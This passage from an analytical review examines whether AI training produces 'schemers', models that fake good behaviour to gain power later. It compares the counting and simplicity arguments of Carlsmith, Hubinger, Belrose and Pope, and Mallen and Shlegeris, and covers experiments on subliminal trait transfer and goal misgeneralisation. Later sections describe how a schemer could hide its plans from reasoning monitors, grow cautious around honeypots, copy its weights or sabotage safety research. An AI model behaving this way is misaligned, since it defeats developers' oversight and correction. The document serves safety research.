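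Some of this remaining difference came from the seed. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a standard knowledge test, and for some biases one seed gave a score near zero while another gave a much higher one. Itzhak and colleagues compared bias scores averaged over three seeds with those of the original developers' fine-tuned models. The correlation across biases was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so the averages accounted for only about 24% and 35% of the variation in the original scores. They consider this good preservation of the original pattern, which seems generous. Part of the mismatch may arise because they fine-tuned with less compute, using LoRA and cutting the Flan data from 15 million examples to 350,000.

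Fine-tuning did not erase differences between OLMo and T5, but this result is hard to use as evidence of path dependence, mainly because the models differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data. The history of pretraining may therefore not have caused the differences. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned. These models are similar in size, but they also come from different developers with different methods.

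A cleaner experiment would pretrain one architecture several times, changing only the data or the seed, and then fine-tune every copy identically. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different data but judged it too expensive. Brown and Young's maze experiments use this design on a small scale.

### A trait that passes through unrelated data

Models with different starting points can even learn different things from the same data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to like owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection to birds. This happened only when the teacher and student started from the same model.

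A very small network shows how this can happen. Let *w* be its only trainable weight, and let it have two outputs:

number output = *q* × *w*

trait output = *p* × *w*

The constants *p* and *q* stay fixed during training. The teacher starts with *w* = *p* = *q* = 1. Training it to raise its trait output to 2 moves *w* to 2, which also raises its number output to 2. A student with the same starting values then learns to copy only the number output. Its *w* also moves to 2, and so does its trait output. Another student starts with *p* = −1 and copies the number output equally well, but its trait output moves from −1 to −2, away from the teacher's.

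Both students fit the numbers, so the numbers don't determine the trait, and which way it moves depends on the starting values. If the random seed sets *p*, this is path dependence. In practice, two language models with different starting points usually also come from different setups, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Cloud and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher's ability passed to a student with the same random starting weights but not to one with different starting weights.

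### How well behaviour reveals a goal

All these experiments infer goals and dispositions from behaviour. Whether an agent has a goal at all depends partly on how well a goal predicts what it does. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of the path an agent takes, one in which it pursues some goal and one in which it is a device that responds to what is in front of it by fixed rules. If the goal explanation makes the path more probable than the device explanation does, and the agent still earns little reward, they count the behaviour as goal misgeneralisation.

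They tried this on a 20 × 20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that went to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. But the researchers generated these paths with simple hand-written rules, so the experiment tested the definition and not a trained network. They also acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

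Brown and Young scored how strongly a trained agent preferred each object, using three quarters of the possible pairs of objects. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training did not require such consistent preferences, so it is reasonable to describe the agents as having goals, at least regarding objects in mazes.

It is less clear how much of this applies to larger systems. Brown and Young's networks have 4.8 million weights, and the language models in the pretraining study have 7 to 11 billion. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work in which partly trained copies of a model were better predictors of what it would memorise by the end of training than smaller, fully trained models were. If the same is true of goals, developers could learn more about a large model's goals from the early stages of its training than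 from a finished small model. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that training a frontier model hundreds of times is infeasible, and that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold after retraining with another seed.

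## Arguments from the number of goals that would fit

If many goals are compatible with good behaviour in training, one might try to predict a system's goal by counting them. The best-known argument of this kind concludes that a capable system will probably be a schemer, a model that behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal it has. Carlsmith (2023) examines the argument in detail in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether advanced systems would fake good behaviour. He uses "schemer" more narrowly, for a model that performs well in training to gain power later for itself or other AI systems.

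### Three premises

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins within an episode, which is roughly the stretch of activity that training scores. The system could earn full reward because it wants gold coins in that episode, because it wants something that nearly always comes with them, or because it wants the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of future time, as long as it understands that it is in training and expects good behaviour now to help it later. The argument runs:

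1. Many different goals would lead to good behaviour in training.
2. Most of them are goals a schemer could have.
3. Training produces each of these goals about equally often.

So training will probably produce a schemer.

Premise 1, that training leaves the system's goal underspecified, holds for schemers only if scheming lowers their performance very little. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its long-term goal, and keep checking for chances to stop behaving well. If that extra reasoning lowers its performance by more than the tolerance ε, schemers are outside the near-optimal set and their number doesn't matter.

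Premise 2 depends on how one counts goals. "Paperclips for ever" can be split into endlessly many goals, one for each colour of paperclip, but "coins in this episode" can also be split by adding preferences between equally fast routes. Carlsmith acknowledges that the space of goals seems infinite and that "count" is a loose substitute for a measure, a rule that gives each set of goals a size.

Premise 3, that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit, is a claim about inductive bias, and premise 1 does not support it. In the coloured-shapes example, four rules fit the data, so counting would give the colour rule a 25% chance, but Scimeca and colleagues' networks used the colour rule almost every time.

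### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith calls the inference from "more schemers fit" to "training probably produces a schemer" the strict counting argument. He doesn't accept it as it stands, because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that could affect how often training produces them, so he sees no good reason to treat each model as equally likely.

He compares the problem to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob picks a restaurant at random, there is a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food. If he chooses the cuisine first and prefers Mexican, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Someone who doesn't know Bob's taste might reasonably put the chance of Chinese food somewhere between 50% and 91%.

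Counting can also mislead when it ignores how strongly a process selects. Most arrangements of car parts are not a working car, yet factories build cars reliably. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would then cancel the schemers' advantage in numbers. He has heard informally that training a model with over a trillion weights may take more than a million steps. But the steps help only if they remove schemers faster than non-schemers. If both kinds of model earn exactly the same reward, the reward can't separate them, and any difference has to come from something else, such as the extra reasoning a schemer has to do.

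Carlsmith gives more weight to the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so we should assign scheming substantial probability unless we have a strong reason to think that training avoids them. The number of goals still matters, but it doesn't determine a precise probability. Carlsmith would not give similar weight to the idea that a model behaves well to get its developers a pay rise, because that requires one peculiar goal.

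He describes the hazy argument as unprincipled and informal, and suspects that it may persuade him partly because people around him take scheming seriously. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and has had standard training on long and varied real-world tasks. This estimate is a personal judgement based on many considerations and could not be derived from a count of goals.

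### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to whether trained networks generalise, a question whose answer is known. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalise, whereas one that overfits (fits the training examples but fails on new ones) can do almost anything on new inputs. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so by premise 3 training should almost always produce a network that overfits.

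Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that answer all the training problems correctly is:

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

A function picked at random from this set would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 attempts, but real networks generalise to new problems.

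Networks can compute the bad functions, although ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite work in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data.

Belrose and Pope trace the error in counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. The result depends on how we divide the outcomes. If the two possibilities are "schemer" and "not a schemer", the chance of a schemer is 50%. If we use the four kinds of well-performing model that Carlsmith lists, it is 25%, and if we count individual goals, it may be close to 100%.

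This refutes premise 3 as a general rule. It is weaker evidence about schemers in particular, because an overfitting network fails the ordinary held-out test and a schemer passes it. The success of deep learning shows that training favours the near-optimal set over the many other functions that fit the training sample, but not which member of that set it favours.

Carlsmith makes a related point in a comment on Belrose and Pope's post, using the example of Bob, who spent last week's free time playing golf in a city with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Counting the options would have led us to expect him to see a film, but learning that he likes golf is little help in predicting which restaurant he will choose. Likewise, to use the evidence on overfitting as evidence against schemers, one would have to identify what training favours about networks that generalise,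 and then show that schemers lack it. Carlsmith also accepts that hazy counting would have given overfitting a substantial probability, and thinks this would have been reasonable before anyone had the evidence.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The weakness of an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming, so a figure this low needs independent support. In support, they briefly note that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly on subtle signs that it could escape. But as one commenter pointed out, language models already behave very differently when given a different prompt. The bias may make schemers less likely, but it is hard to see how it could justify a figure of 0.1%.

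### Counting with probabilities attached

A count becomes useful once we multiply it by how readily training produces each goal. If we give every goal that fits a relative probability, then:

chance of a schemer = total for scheming goals / total for all goals that fit

Suppose 99 scheming goals and one non-scheming goal fit the training data. The relative probabilities below are invented.

| Each scheming goal | The non-scheming goal | Chance of a schemer |
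|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 99% |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 9% |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ | 99.999% |

In the second row, the scheming goals total 99 × 2⁻²⁰ and the single non-scheming goal has 1,024 × 2⁻²⁰, so the probability of a scheming goal is 99/1,123. Every row has the same number of goals, yet scheming ranges from unlikely to almost certain. Writers still cite the number of scheming goals as a reason to expect schemers, and critics reply that the number is not evidence until someone connects it with the solutions that neural networks favour.

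Hubinger tried to supply the missing probabilities in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's post. He agreed that counting functions gives the wrong answer, and proposed counting programs instead. Suppose a program is an endless string of bits, each chosen by a coin toss. If the first *n* bits determine everything the program does, then a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all such strings produce that behaviour, because the remaining bits can take any value.

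Suppose a general rule for addition takes *n* bits, which gives it a share of 2^(−*n*). A program that memorises needs more, say 2*n* bits for its basic machinery and *m* for its arbitrary answers to new problems. Each such program has a share of 2^(−2*n*−*m*), and there are 2^*m* of them, so their combined share is 2^(−2*n*), which doesn't depend on the number of ways to overfit. If *n* is 20, the general rule is about a million times more likely than all the memorising programs combined, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise.

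The same calculation can favour schemers. Let the intended goal take *a* bits. Let a scheming goal take *l* bits to specify that the system wants something in the long term, and *b* more to specify what. If every choice of those *b* bits gives a usable goal, then:

total for scheming goals = 2^*b* × 2^(−*l*−*b*) = 2^(−*l*)

total for the intended goal = 2^(−*a*)

With *a* = 20, *l* = 15 and *b* = 10, each scheming goal is 32 times less likely than the intended one, but there are 1,024 of them, so the chance of a schemer is 97%. If *l* is 25 instead, the chance falls to 3%. The result depends on whether "some long-term goal" takes fewer bits to specify than the intended goal does. Hubinger thinks it does, but this is an assumption in the calculation.

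One commenter noted that the model also allows only one non-scheming goal, although a system might represent many things that track its reward almost perfectly. One of the post's authors objected that giving short programs exponentially more probability is a substantive assumption about what is likely, and that results about idealised programs may not apply to neural networks. Hubinger replied that he uses the formalism to avoid mistakes in reasoning and doesn't regard it as strong evidence for schemers. He would be happy to count a network's actual weight settings instead, as the volume account of inductive bias suggests, but doesn't think researchers understand them well enough.

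Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's post based a measure on what networks compute. A capable network makes many predictions about the distant future, but it needs to compute something that closely tracks reward only once. If its goal were a random combination of its internal predictions, and training kept only combinations that led to high reward, most of the remaining combinations might concern the distant future. The argument requires a network that has a separate place for its goal and must reason about its own training to do well. The commenter also admits that it is unclear whether training resembles such a random draw.

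### Simplicity arguments for schemers

Another argument for expecting schemers starts from the claim that training favors simple solutions. Because so many goals would motivate scheming, some are likely to be very simple, while the goals of well-performing non-schemers have to be more specific. The number of goals matters in this argument only because a larger set is more likely to contain a very simple one, just as a town with more Chinese restaurants is more likely to have an outstanding one.

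Carlsmith reports that Hubinger measures simplicity by program length, which depends on the choice of programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the weights the network uses. Some writers call an outcome simple merely because it is probable, which makes "training prefers simple solutions" true by definition and useless as evidence.

Carlsmith estimates how many weights a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million weights, or one millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. A simpler goal can therefore save weights only in directing the model's behaviour at one concept rather than another. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick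 out any of them. At one weight per bit, the saving is at most about 50 weights, or one part in 20 billion.

Whether 50 weights are negligible depends on why training prefers simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that simple goals help by freeing weights for other work that earns reward, in which case 50 weights in a trillion hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves a solution's probability, as in Hubinger's calculation, saving 50 bits multiplies the odds by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A simplicity argument for schemers therefore needs evidence that their goals are simpler and evidence of how steeply probability falls as complexity rises.

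If the fall were very steep and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a system trained entirely on collecting gold coins should end up with the hydrogen goal, which Carlsmith doubts. One could answer that goals connected with training are simpler for the network to adopt, but that would also favour collecting coins and getting reward, which are goals a non-schemer could have.

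Schemers also have to do extra reasoning, which may require additional weights as well as time. Carlsmith guesses that these disadvantages substantially outweigh any benefit from a simpler goal. Slow reasoning can reduce a system's reward, for example if developers penalise long answers. It may also disadvantage a solution more directly, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces each token.

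In his calculation, Hubinger treats the goal as a separate component that one could replace without changing the rest of the network. Belrose and Pope instead think that a network learns many habits suited to particular contexts, and that a goal is just a summary people give of the resulting behaviour. Carlsmith replies that people do act on goals they explicitly represent, as when someone buys a flight because they want to go to New York. But if Belrose and Pope are right about neural networks, Hubinger's *a* and *l* may not correspond to anything inside a network.

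### Simplicity arguments for the intended goal

Optimists can make the opposite mistake by arguing that training will find the goal the developers intended because it favours simple solutions. This assumes that the intended goal is simpler by whatever measure describes training's actual bias. In CoinRun, training favoured moving right over the intended goal. Those agents were not schemers, so they are not evidence for the pessimistic argument either.

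Belrose and Pope come close to this mistake when they write that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", because otherwise it would not be economically useful. As commenters pointed out, developers choose architectures and data partly by how well the networks do on tests. Useful networks are evidence that choosing this way works for the behaviour people have tested, but a schemer would do well on the same tests.

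A preference for simplicity might help with facts but not with goals. Patterns in the world are often simple, so a learner that favours simple hypotheses will tend to predict well. Carlsmith notes that this explanation applies less readily to goals, because there is generally no true goal for the simpler hypothesis to match.

Some intended goals may nevertheless be very simple. Carlsmith gives the example of getting gold coins within the episode, and reports that Hubinger and his co-authors consider minimising error in predicting the next token about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is part of why Hubinger is less worried about schemers arising in pretraining. Following instructions helpfully and honestly looks more complicated, so an optimistic argument that works for pretraining may fail for later stages.

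Experiments could replace some of these assumptions. Researchers could compare a model that has the intended goal with one deliberately trained to scheme, provided both behave equally well in training. Soligo, Turner and colleagues made a similar comparison between narrow and general misbehaviour.

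## Arguments that turn on whether training is path-dependent

Counting possible goals does not show how often training produces each one, so an argument about schemers also needs an account of how training selects among them. Hubinger offers two in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Under what he calls high path dependence, the route that training takes determines which model results, while under low path dependence only the properties of the finished model matter. He concludes that training will produce a deceptively aligned model by default in either case. Carlsmith, who examined the same question a year later, thinks scheming is more likely if the route matters.

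### Hubinger's two scenarios

In both scenarios, developers train the model in such varied and difficult environments that it can do well only by fully understanding what they want. For example, a CoinRun agent that always ran right would lose reward on levels where the coin was elsewhere, until training changed it. Hubinger then compares three classes of model that would all behave perfectly in such training.

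An internally aligned model has the developers' goal as its own. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model has a different long-term goal and behaves well in order to get through training. Hubinger compares the corrigible model to a duckling, which hatches without knowing what its mother looks like and finds her by following the first thing it sees. This rule fails if a human is present when the duckling hatches.

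For the case where training is highly path-dependent, Hubinger asks how many steps lead to each class of model and how much each step improves performance. Early in training, the model learns about the world and picks up proxies, which are rough goals that usually go together with reward. Eventually it learns that it is in training and how training works, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness. The routes to the three classes differ in what happens around that point.

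To become internally aligned, the model must perfect its proxies before it understands training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for a complex goal, because each correction to a proxy helps less than the last, and gradient descent would have to keep making these corrections even when learning about the world would help more. To become corrigibly aligned, the model must replace its proxies with a pointer to what it knows about the developers' wishes. The pointer also needs many corrections, since "what this person says" and "what the head of the company says" will sometimes conflict.

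Deceptive alignment needs only one change: the model's existing goals must extend beyond the current episode. A model whose goal is to collect gold coins for ever, and which understands training, will do whatever training rewards so that it can collect coins later. Its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows. Its goal then no longer affects its reward, so only regularisation can still change the goal during training.

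Suppose, for example, that perfect behaviour would earn a model 10 more points of reward. If each correction to a pointer closes half the remaining gap, the gains are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and it takes seven corrections to come within 0.1 points of the maximum. Extending the goal's time horizon instead would gain all 10 points at once.

Carlsmith objects that gradient descent cannot make such a change all at once. It follows the slope of the loss, so it will lengthen the model's time horizon only if a small extension brings a small gain. If an extension brings no gain until the model can also plan for the long term, the slope towards scheming is zero and the 10 points have no influence. He doesn't rule out a gradual route, because networks have so many weights that one may exist. He also points out that a model that wanted reward within the episode would close the gap just as completely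 as a schemer. Hubinger considers such a model unlikely, because reward is complicated to specify in terms of the model's surroundings.

In the low path dependence case, Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. He treats each model as having a picture of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. All three classes need much the same picture and procedure, so the difference in complexity comes from the goal. An internally aligned model has to specify everything the developers want, and a corrigibly aligned model needs an accurate pointer to it. A deceptively aligned model can have the simplest possible long-term goal, and that goal stays just as simple when the developers want something more complex. Carlsmith's estimate that a simpler goal saves very few weights applies here too.

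A bias towards speed favours the other two classes, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning. Hubinger doubts that this will help much, because he expects developers to move away from fast, small models to get better performance. He cites double descent, in which test error peaks near the smallest network size that can fit the training data, then falls as the network grows. But double descent compares networks of different sizes, so it is weak evidence about whether a single large network would learn a faster or slower solution.

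Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both scenarios plausible. In the comments he estimates, off the top of his head, a 90% chance that reinforcement learning in complex environments would eventually produce deceptive alignment if developers scaled it up indefinitely, and a 70% chance for language modelling.

### What his evidence supports

Hubinger supports the high path-dependence scenario with results in which repeated runs differ. One is McCoy and colleagues' experiment with 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT, which is good evidence of variation between runs. However, his argument also requires the deceptive goal to persist within a run once it forms, and two runs can end differently even if neither kept anything from its early stages. Juneja and colleagues' finding that networks near the centre of a cluster became more settled is closer to the evidence he needs,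 though it concerns shortcuts in classifying sentences.

He also cites reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail depending on the seed. The failed runs lie outside the near-optimal set, so they provide little evidence about which of several well-rewarded goals a successful run will learn.

Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, where a solution found late in training replaces earlier ones. A questioner at the talk reported that grokking disappears without weight decay, and Hubinger agreed that weight decay was mostly responsible. This fits the two-weight model, where weight decay gradually removes the effects of training history. The exchange suggests that low path dependence is more plausible for long training with weight decay than for training in general. Carlsmith adds that all runs could converge on one algorithm partly because gradient descent has to build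 it in a certain order.

Hubinger also cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of gradient descent with random sampling, which is one of his main pieces of evidence for low path dependence. Carlsmith notes that their result is compatible with the BERT result, even though Hubinger uses the BERT result as a main piece of evidence for high path dependence.

Hubinger's argument within the high scenario also fits poorly with the evidence for that scenario. The argument predicts that most runs will take the same route, to a schemer. That is a strong inductive bias without a closed form, and it would produce little variation between runs. If runs do vary widely, one would have to add up the probabilities of every route to each class, as Hubinger acknowledges, but he looks only at the route he finds most plausible for each. A class with a single route of probability 5% would be less likely than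 a class with a hundred routes of probability 0.1% each.

When asked, Hubinger said that the two scenarios do not cover every possibility. He said training might fall somewhere between them, or a run's outcome might be predictable both from its early stages and from other runs. He treats the scenarios as mutually exclusive to keep the talk simple, and suggests interpolating between their conclusions. Interpolation works only if real cases lie on a line between the two scenarios. Qin and colleagues' question-forming networks did not, because both kinds of prediction were good with some training data and poor with other data.

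### Carlsmith's division between route and result

Carlsmith keeps the useful part of Hubinger's distinction but puts little weight on the term "path dependence", because he doesn't want to assume that the properties on Hebbar and Hubinger's list occur together. He asks separately whether another random start would give an importantly different result, whether a slightly different training process would, and whether gradient descent might have built a different model if it could skip straight to the end instead of having to build the model in a certain order.

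Evolution illustrates the third question. Animals may lack wheels because no series of useful intermediate stages leads to one. If so, the order in which parts evolve matters a great deal, even if evolution would fail to produce wheels every time it was rerun.

Carlsmith therefore sorts the arguments about scheming by whether their premises concern the path that training takes or the final properties of the model. He discusses two arguments of the first kind. In one, a model happens to acquire an ambitious long-term goal that is correlated with reward, and starts to scheme once it understands training. In the other, a model becomes situationally aware while its goal still earns less than full reward, and gradient descent moves it to the nearest goal that earns more. So many goals would motivate scheming that one of them is likely to be close.

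Non-schemers may be closer still, because earlier training has already moved the model towards them. A model that has learned to collect round gold objects needs only a small correction to collect gold coins. The large number of scheming goals also matters less if all of them require the same difficult change, such as caring about what happens after the episode. If the model's goal is really a collection of habits suited to short episodes, gradient descent would have to redirect many of them to make the model a schemer.

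Carlsmith expects a direct comparison of models' final properties to favour non-schemers, because schemers have to do extra reasoning. He thinks scheming is most likely to arise if training comes across a suitable goal early and then gets stuck with it, so path dependence would raise the risk. This is his real disagreement with Hubinger, who expects schemers whether or not training is path-dependent, because he thinks simplicity will count for more than speed.

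Carlsmith's two kinds of argument, those about the path training takes and those about the model it produces, can both apply to the same training run. A bias toward speed, for example, could influence the path as well as the final model. It might even matter more early in training, when a model has little capacity to spare for long-term plans.

### Path dependence as part of a prior

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 post by Mallen and Shlegeris, groups the arguments differently. It treats a model's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Mallen and Shlegeris trace this in a causal diagram that runs from the model's actions, through reward, to the pattern's influence after deployment.

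Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible in their basic version. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence over the deployed model, for its own sake. Schemers want something that this influence would help them get. The third kind is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing a grader, that together earn full reward. Selection by behaviour cannot decide between the three, so the post adds an "implicit prior", by analogy with Bayesian inference:

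chance of a motivation ∝ prior × success of its behaviour under selection

The prior covers everything except selection by behaviour. It includes habits from pretraining, preferences for simplicity and speed, and the number of scheming goals. The list ends with arguments about path dependence, in parentheses.

This grouping separates what reward can determine from what it cannot. It also allows for motivations that earn slightly less than the maximum reward, which one would miss by considering only the highest-reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably finish training without learning some ways of cheating that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

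But the grouping combines features of the setup that apply to every run, such as a preference for simplicity, with events in a single run. In the post's example of such an event, a model gets caught cheating a few times early on and never tries again, although subtler cheating would have earned more reward. Suppose each early attempt has an even chance of being caught, and the model gives up only if its first three attempts are all caught. One run in eight then ends without the cheating. A prior can include that frequency, but it leaves out the fact that developers could prevent the cheating in every run by making sure to catch the first three attempts. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model would not be very helpful if training were strongly path-dependent in this way.

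Kokotajlo (2025) does not distinguish the terms at all. *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, suggests that the final goals might be "path-dependent on the 'prior'" that pretraining creates. However, if all the runs being compared start from one pretrained model, that prior contributes to the inductive bias. Kokotajlo later calls the way an agent extends its principles to unfamiliar situations "random/path-dependent", and gives the example of a student whose answer to a philosophical puzzle depends on a film seen the day before. The film is a recent experience, which can affect an agent's choices even if every training run would have produced the same agent.

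### Five faulty inferences

Even when many goals fit the training data, inductive bias can make the outcome regular, whether or not anyone knows the bias in advance. Kokotajlo gives an example based on the maze in which the cheese was always near the top right corner. An agent could learn to get the cheese, to go to the corner and then get the cheese, or to get the cheese in the corner but avoid it elsewhere. All three earn the same reward in training. The agents learned to go to the corner, and Kokotajlo attributes this to inductive bias.

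The opposite mistake is to conclude from agreement between runs that the data determined the goal. A laboratory that trained ten agents on the original CoinRun levels and found no differences between them might decide that its reward had trained them to pursue coins, when they had learned to go right. The laboratory can use the agreement to predict how an eleventh run of the same setup would turn out, but to find out which goal the agents learned, it has to test them on levels where the coin has been moved.

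Inductive bias can still shape results when training runs disagree, though people may attribute those results to chance alone. McCoy and colleagues' BERT networks clearly favoured the word-overlap shortcut, even though how much they relied on it varied with the seed. The same applies to goals. If one setup produced schemers in 40% of runs and another in 2%, results would vary between runs in both, but developers would still have every reason to study the difference between the setups.

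A strong bias also doesn't imply that early intervention is useless. Scimeca and colleagues' networks nearly always learned colour from random starts, but kept using shape if they had learned it first. If Hubinger is right about his high path-dependence scenario, it is another example. Almost every run would produce a schemer, because models come to understand training before their goals are accurate. Developers might prevent that outcome if they could reverse the order, but they couldn't judge from the strength of the bias whether this was possible.

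Finally, a successful early intervention does not imply that ordinary runs diverge. In the two-weight model with small random starts, an early phase of training greatly changed the test prediction, but ordinary runs barely differed. Brown and Young's results on the order of goals likewise do not show whether maze agents with the same training would have differed from one another.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

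These mistakes matter because each diagnosis calls for a different remedy.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several goals fit the training data | Add situations in which those goals lead to different actions | Nobody has thought of the goal the model actually learns, or two goals lead to the same actions in every situation |
| Training favours an unwanted goal | Change the architecture, starting weights, optimiser or regularisation | The change harms performance or favours another unwanted goal |
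| Goals vary between ordinary runs | Train several models and choose one | No test can identify the good ones |
| Early events have lasting effects | Inspect the model early, and control the order of training | Later training erases the correction, or the unwanted goal forms afterwards |

Retraining CoinRun agents with new seeds would not have helped, because they would have gone to the right again. Putting the coin in random places in 2% of the levels took little effort and largely worked. But extra data help only with alternatives that someone has thought of. For example, Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed in whether they relied on the red or the green channel of an image, and a training set designed to separate colour from shape could easily have left the choice of channel undecided.

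Whether choosing among several runs works depends on how rare good runs are. Hubinger describes developers as being "some number of bits underwater", meaning training favours deceptive models by some power of two. If we read this as odds across runs, 10 bits means about one run in a thousand gives an acceptable model. He thinks developers might be able to overcome a gap of that size, perhaps by combining models. With 10,000 bits, the odds would be about one in 10³⁰¹⁰, and developers would have to change the training process fundamentally. Hubinger says the true figure is unclear.

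If goals persist, it is attractive to check them early, because a model that is not yet deceptive has no reason to hide anything. Hubinger suggests using interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to find and correct bad proxies at this stage. Carlsmith proposes testing a model's goals thoroughly before it develops situational awareness, but he lists several obstacles. Developers may not think of every long-term goal that correlates with reward, and may be unable to tell when situational awareness begins. A model pretrained on text may already be close to having it. The model could also acquire a long-term goal later, for example by reflecting on what it wants.

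### Why more data may not expose a schemer

Adding data is the natural remedy for underspecification, but it may fail with a schemer. Compare a schemer with an aligned model on the same training examples:

difference in total loss = sum over all examples of (schemer's loss − aligned model's loss)

If the two behave identically in training, every term is zero, and a new example adds another zero unless the schemer behaves differently on it. A labelled red circle shows that one of the coloured-shapes rules is wrong, but a schemer that recognises a new example as training will behave well on it. The schemer misbehaves only when it believes that training can no longer correct it. As long as that belief is accurate, the developers can't turn its bad behaviour into a training example.

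Data can still distinguish a schemer from some other misaligned models. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that wants reward for its own sake should accept, while a schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse, as an aligned model would.

One objection to the premise of identical behaviour is that a schemer may misjudge its situation. Developers can set up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave without being caught, and Mallen and Shlegeris think schemers might struggle to distinguish these from real ones. If a schemer falls for one honeypot in a hundred, 300 independent tests have a 95% chance of catching it.

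Hubinger also expects honeypots to catch some early deceptive models. But he thinks training a model on its failures would probably make it more cautious, because that is a smaller change than replacing its goal. If the model then fell for only one honeypot in 100,000, another 300 tests would have a 0.3% chance of catching it. Hubinger still recommends honeypots, since researchers could learn a lot from studying a confirmed case of deception.

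Scheming may also lower reward in training, and not only because of the extra reasoning. Carlsmith expects a larger loss if the model actively undermines its developers. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a schemer may want to do things that reduce its chance of being selected, such as copying its weights elsewhere or doing poor work on safety research. In these cases the difference in loss is no longer zero, so training pushes against scheming. How much this matters depends on whether the difference is large enough to affect the model before training ends.

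The premise is also false early in training. A model that has a long-term goal but doesn't yet understand training has no reason to imitate an aligned model. It will pursue its goal openly and lose reward when that conflicts with the task. Ordinary data can remove the goal at this stage, which is why Carlsmith puts so much weight on what happens before the model becomes situationally aware.

If none of these objections holds, developers need evidence that can distinguish the two models even when they behave the same way. Hubinger doubts that reading a model's written reasoning is enough, because a schemer can learn to leave out its plans. He estimates that this check would provide only about two bits of evidence. A tool that could read the model's goal from its internal workings would provide much more, but he warns that training a model until the tool stops finding deception could teach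 the model to hide it.
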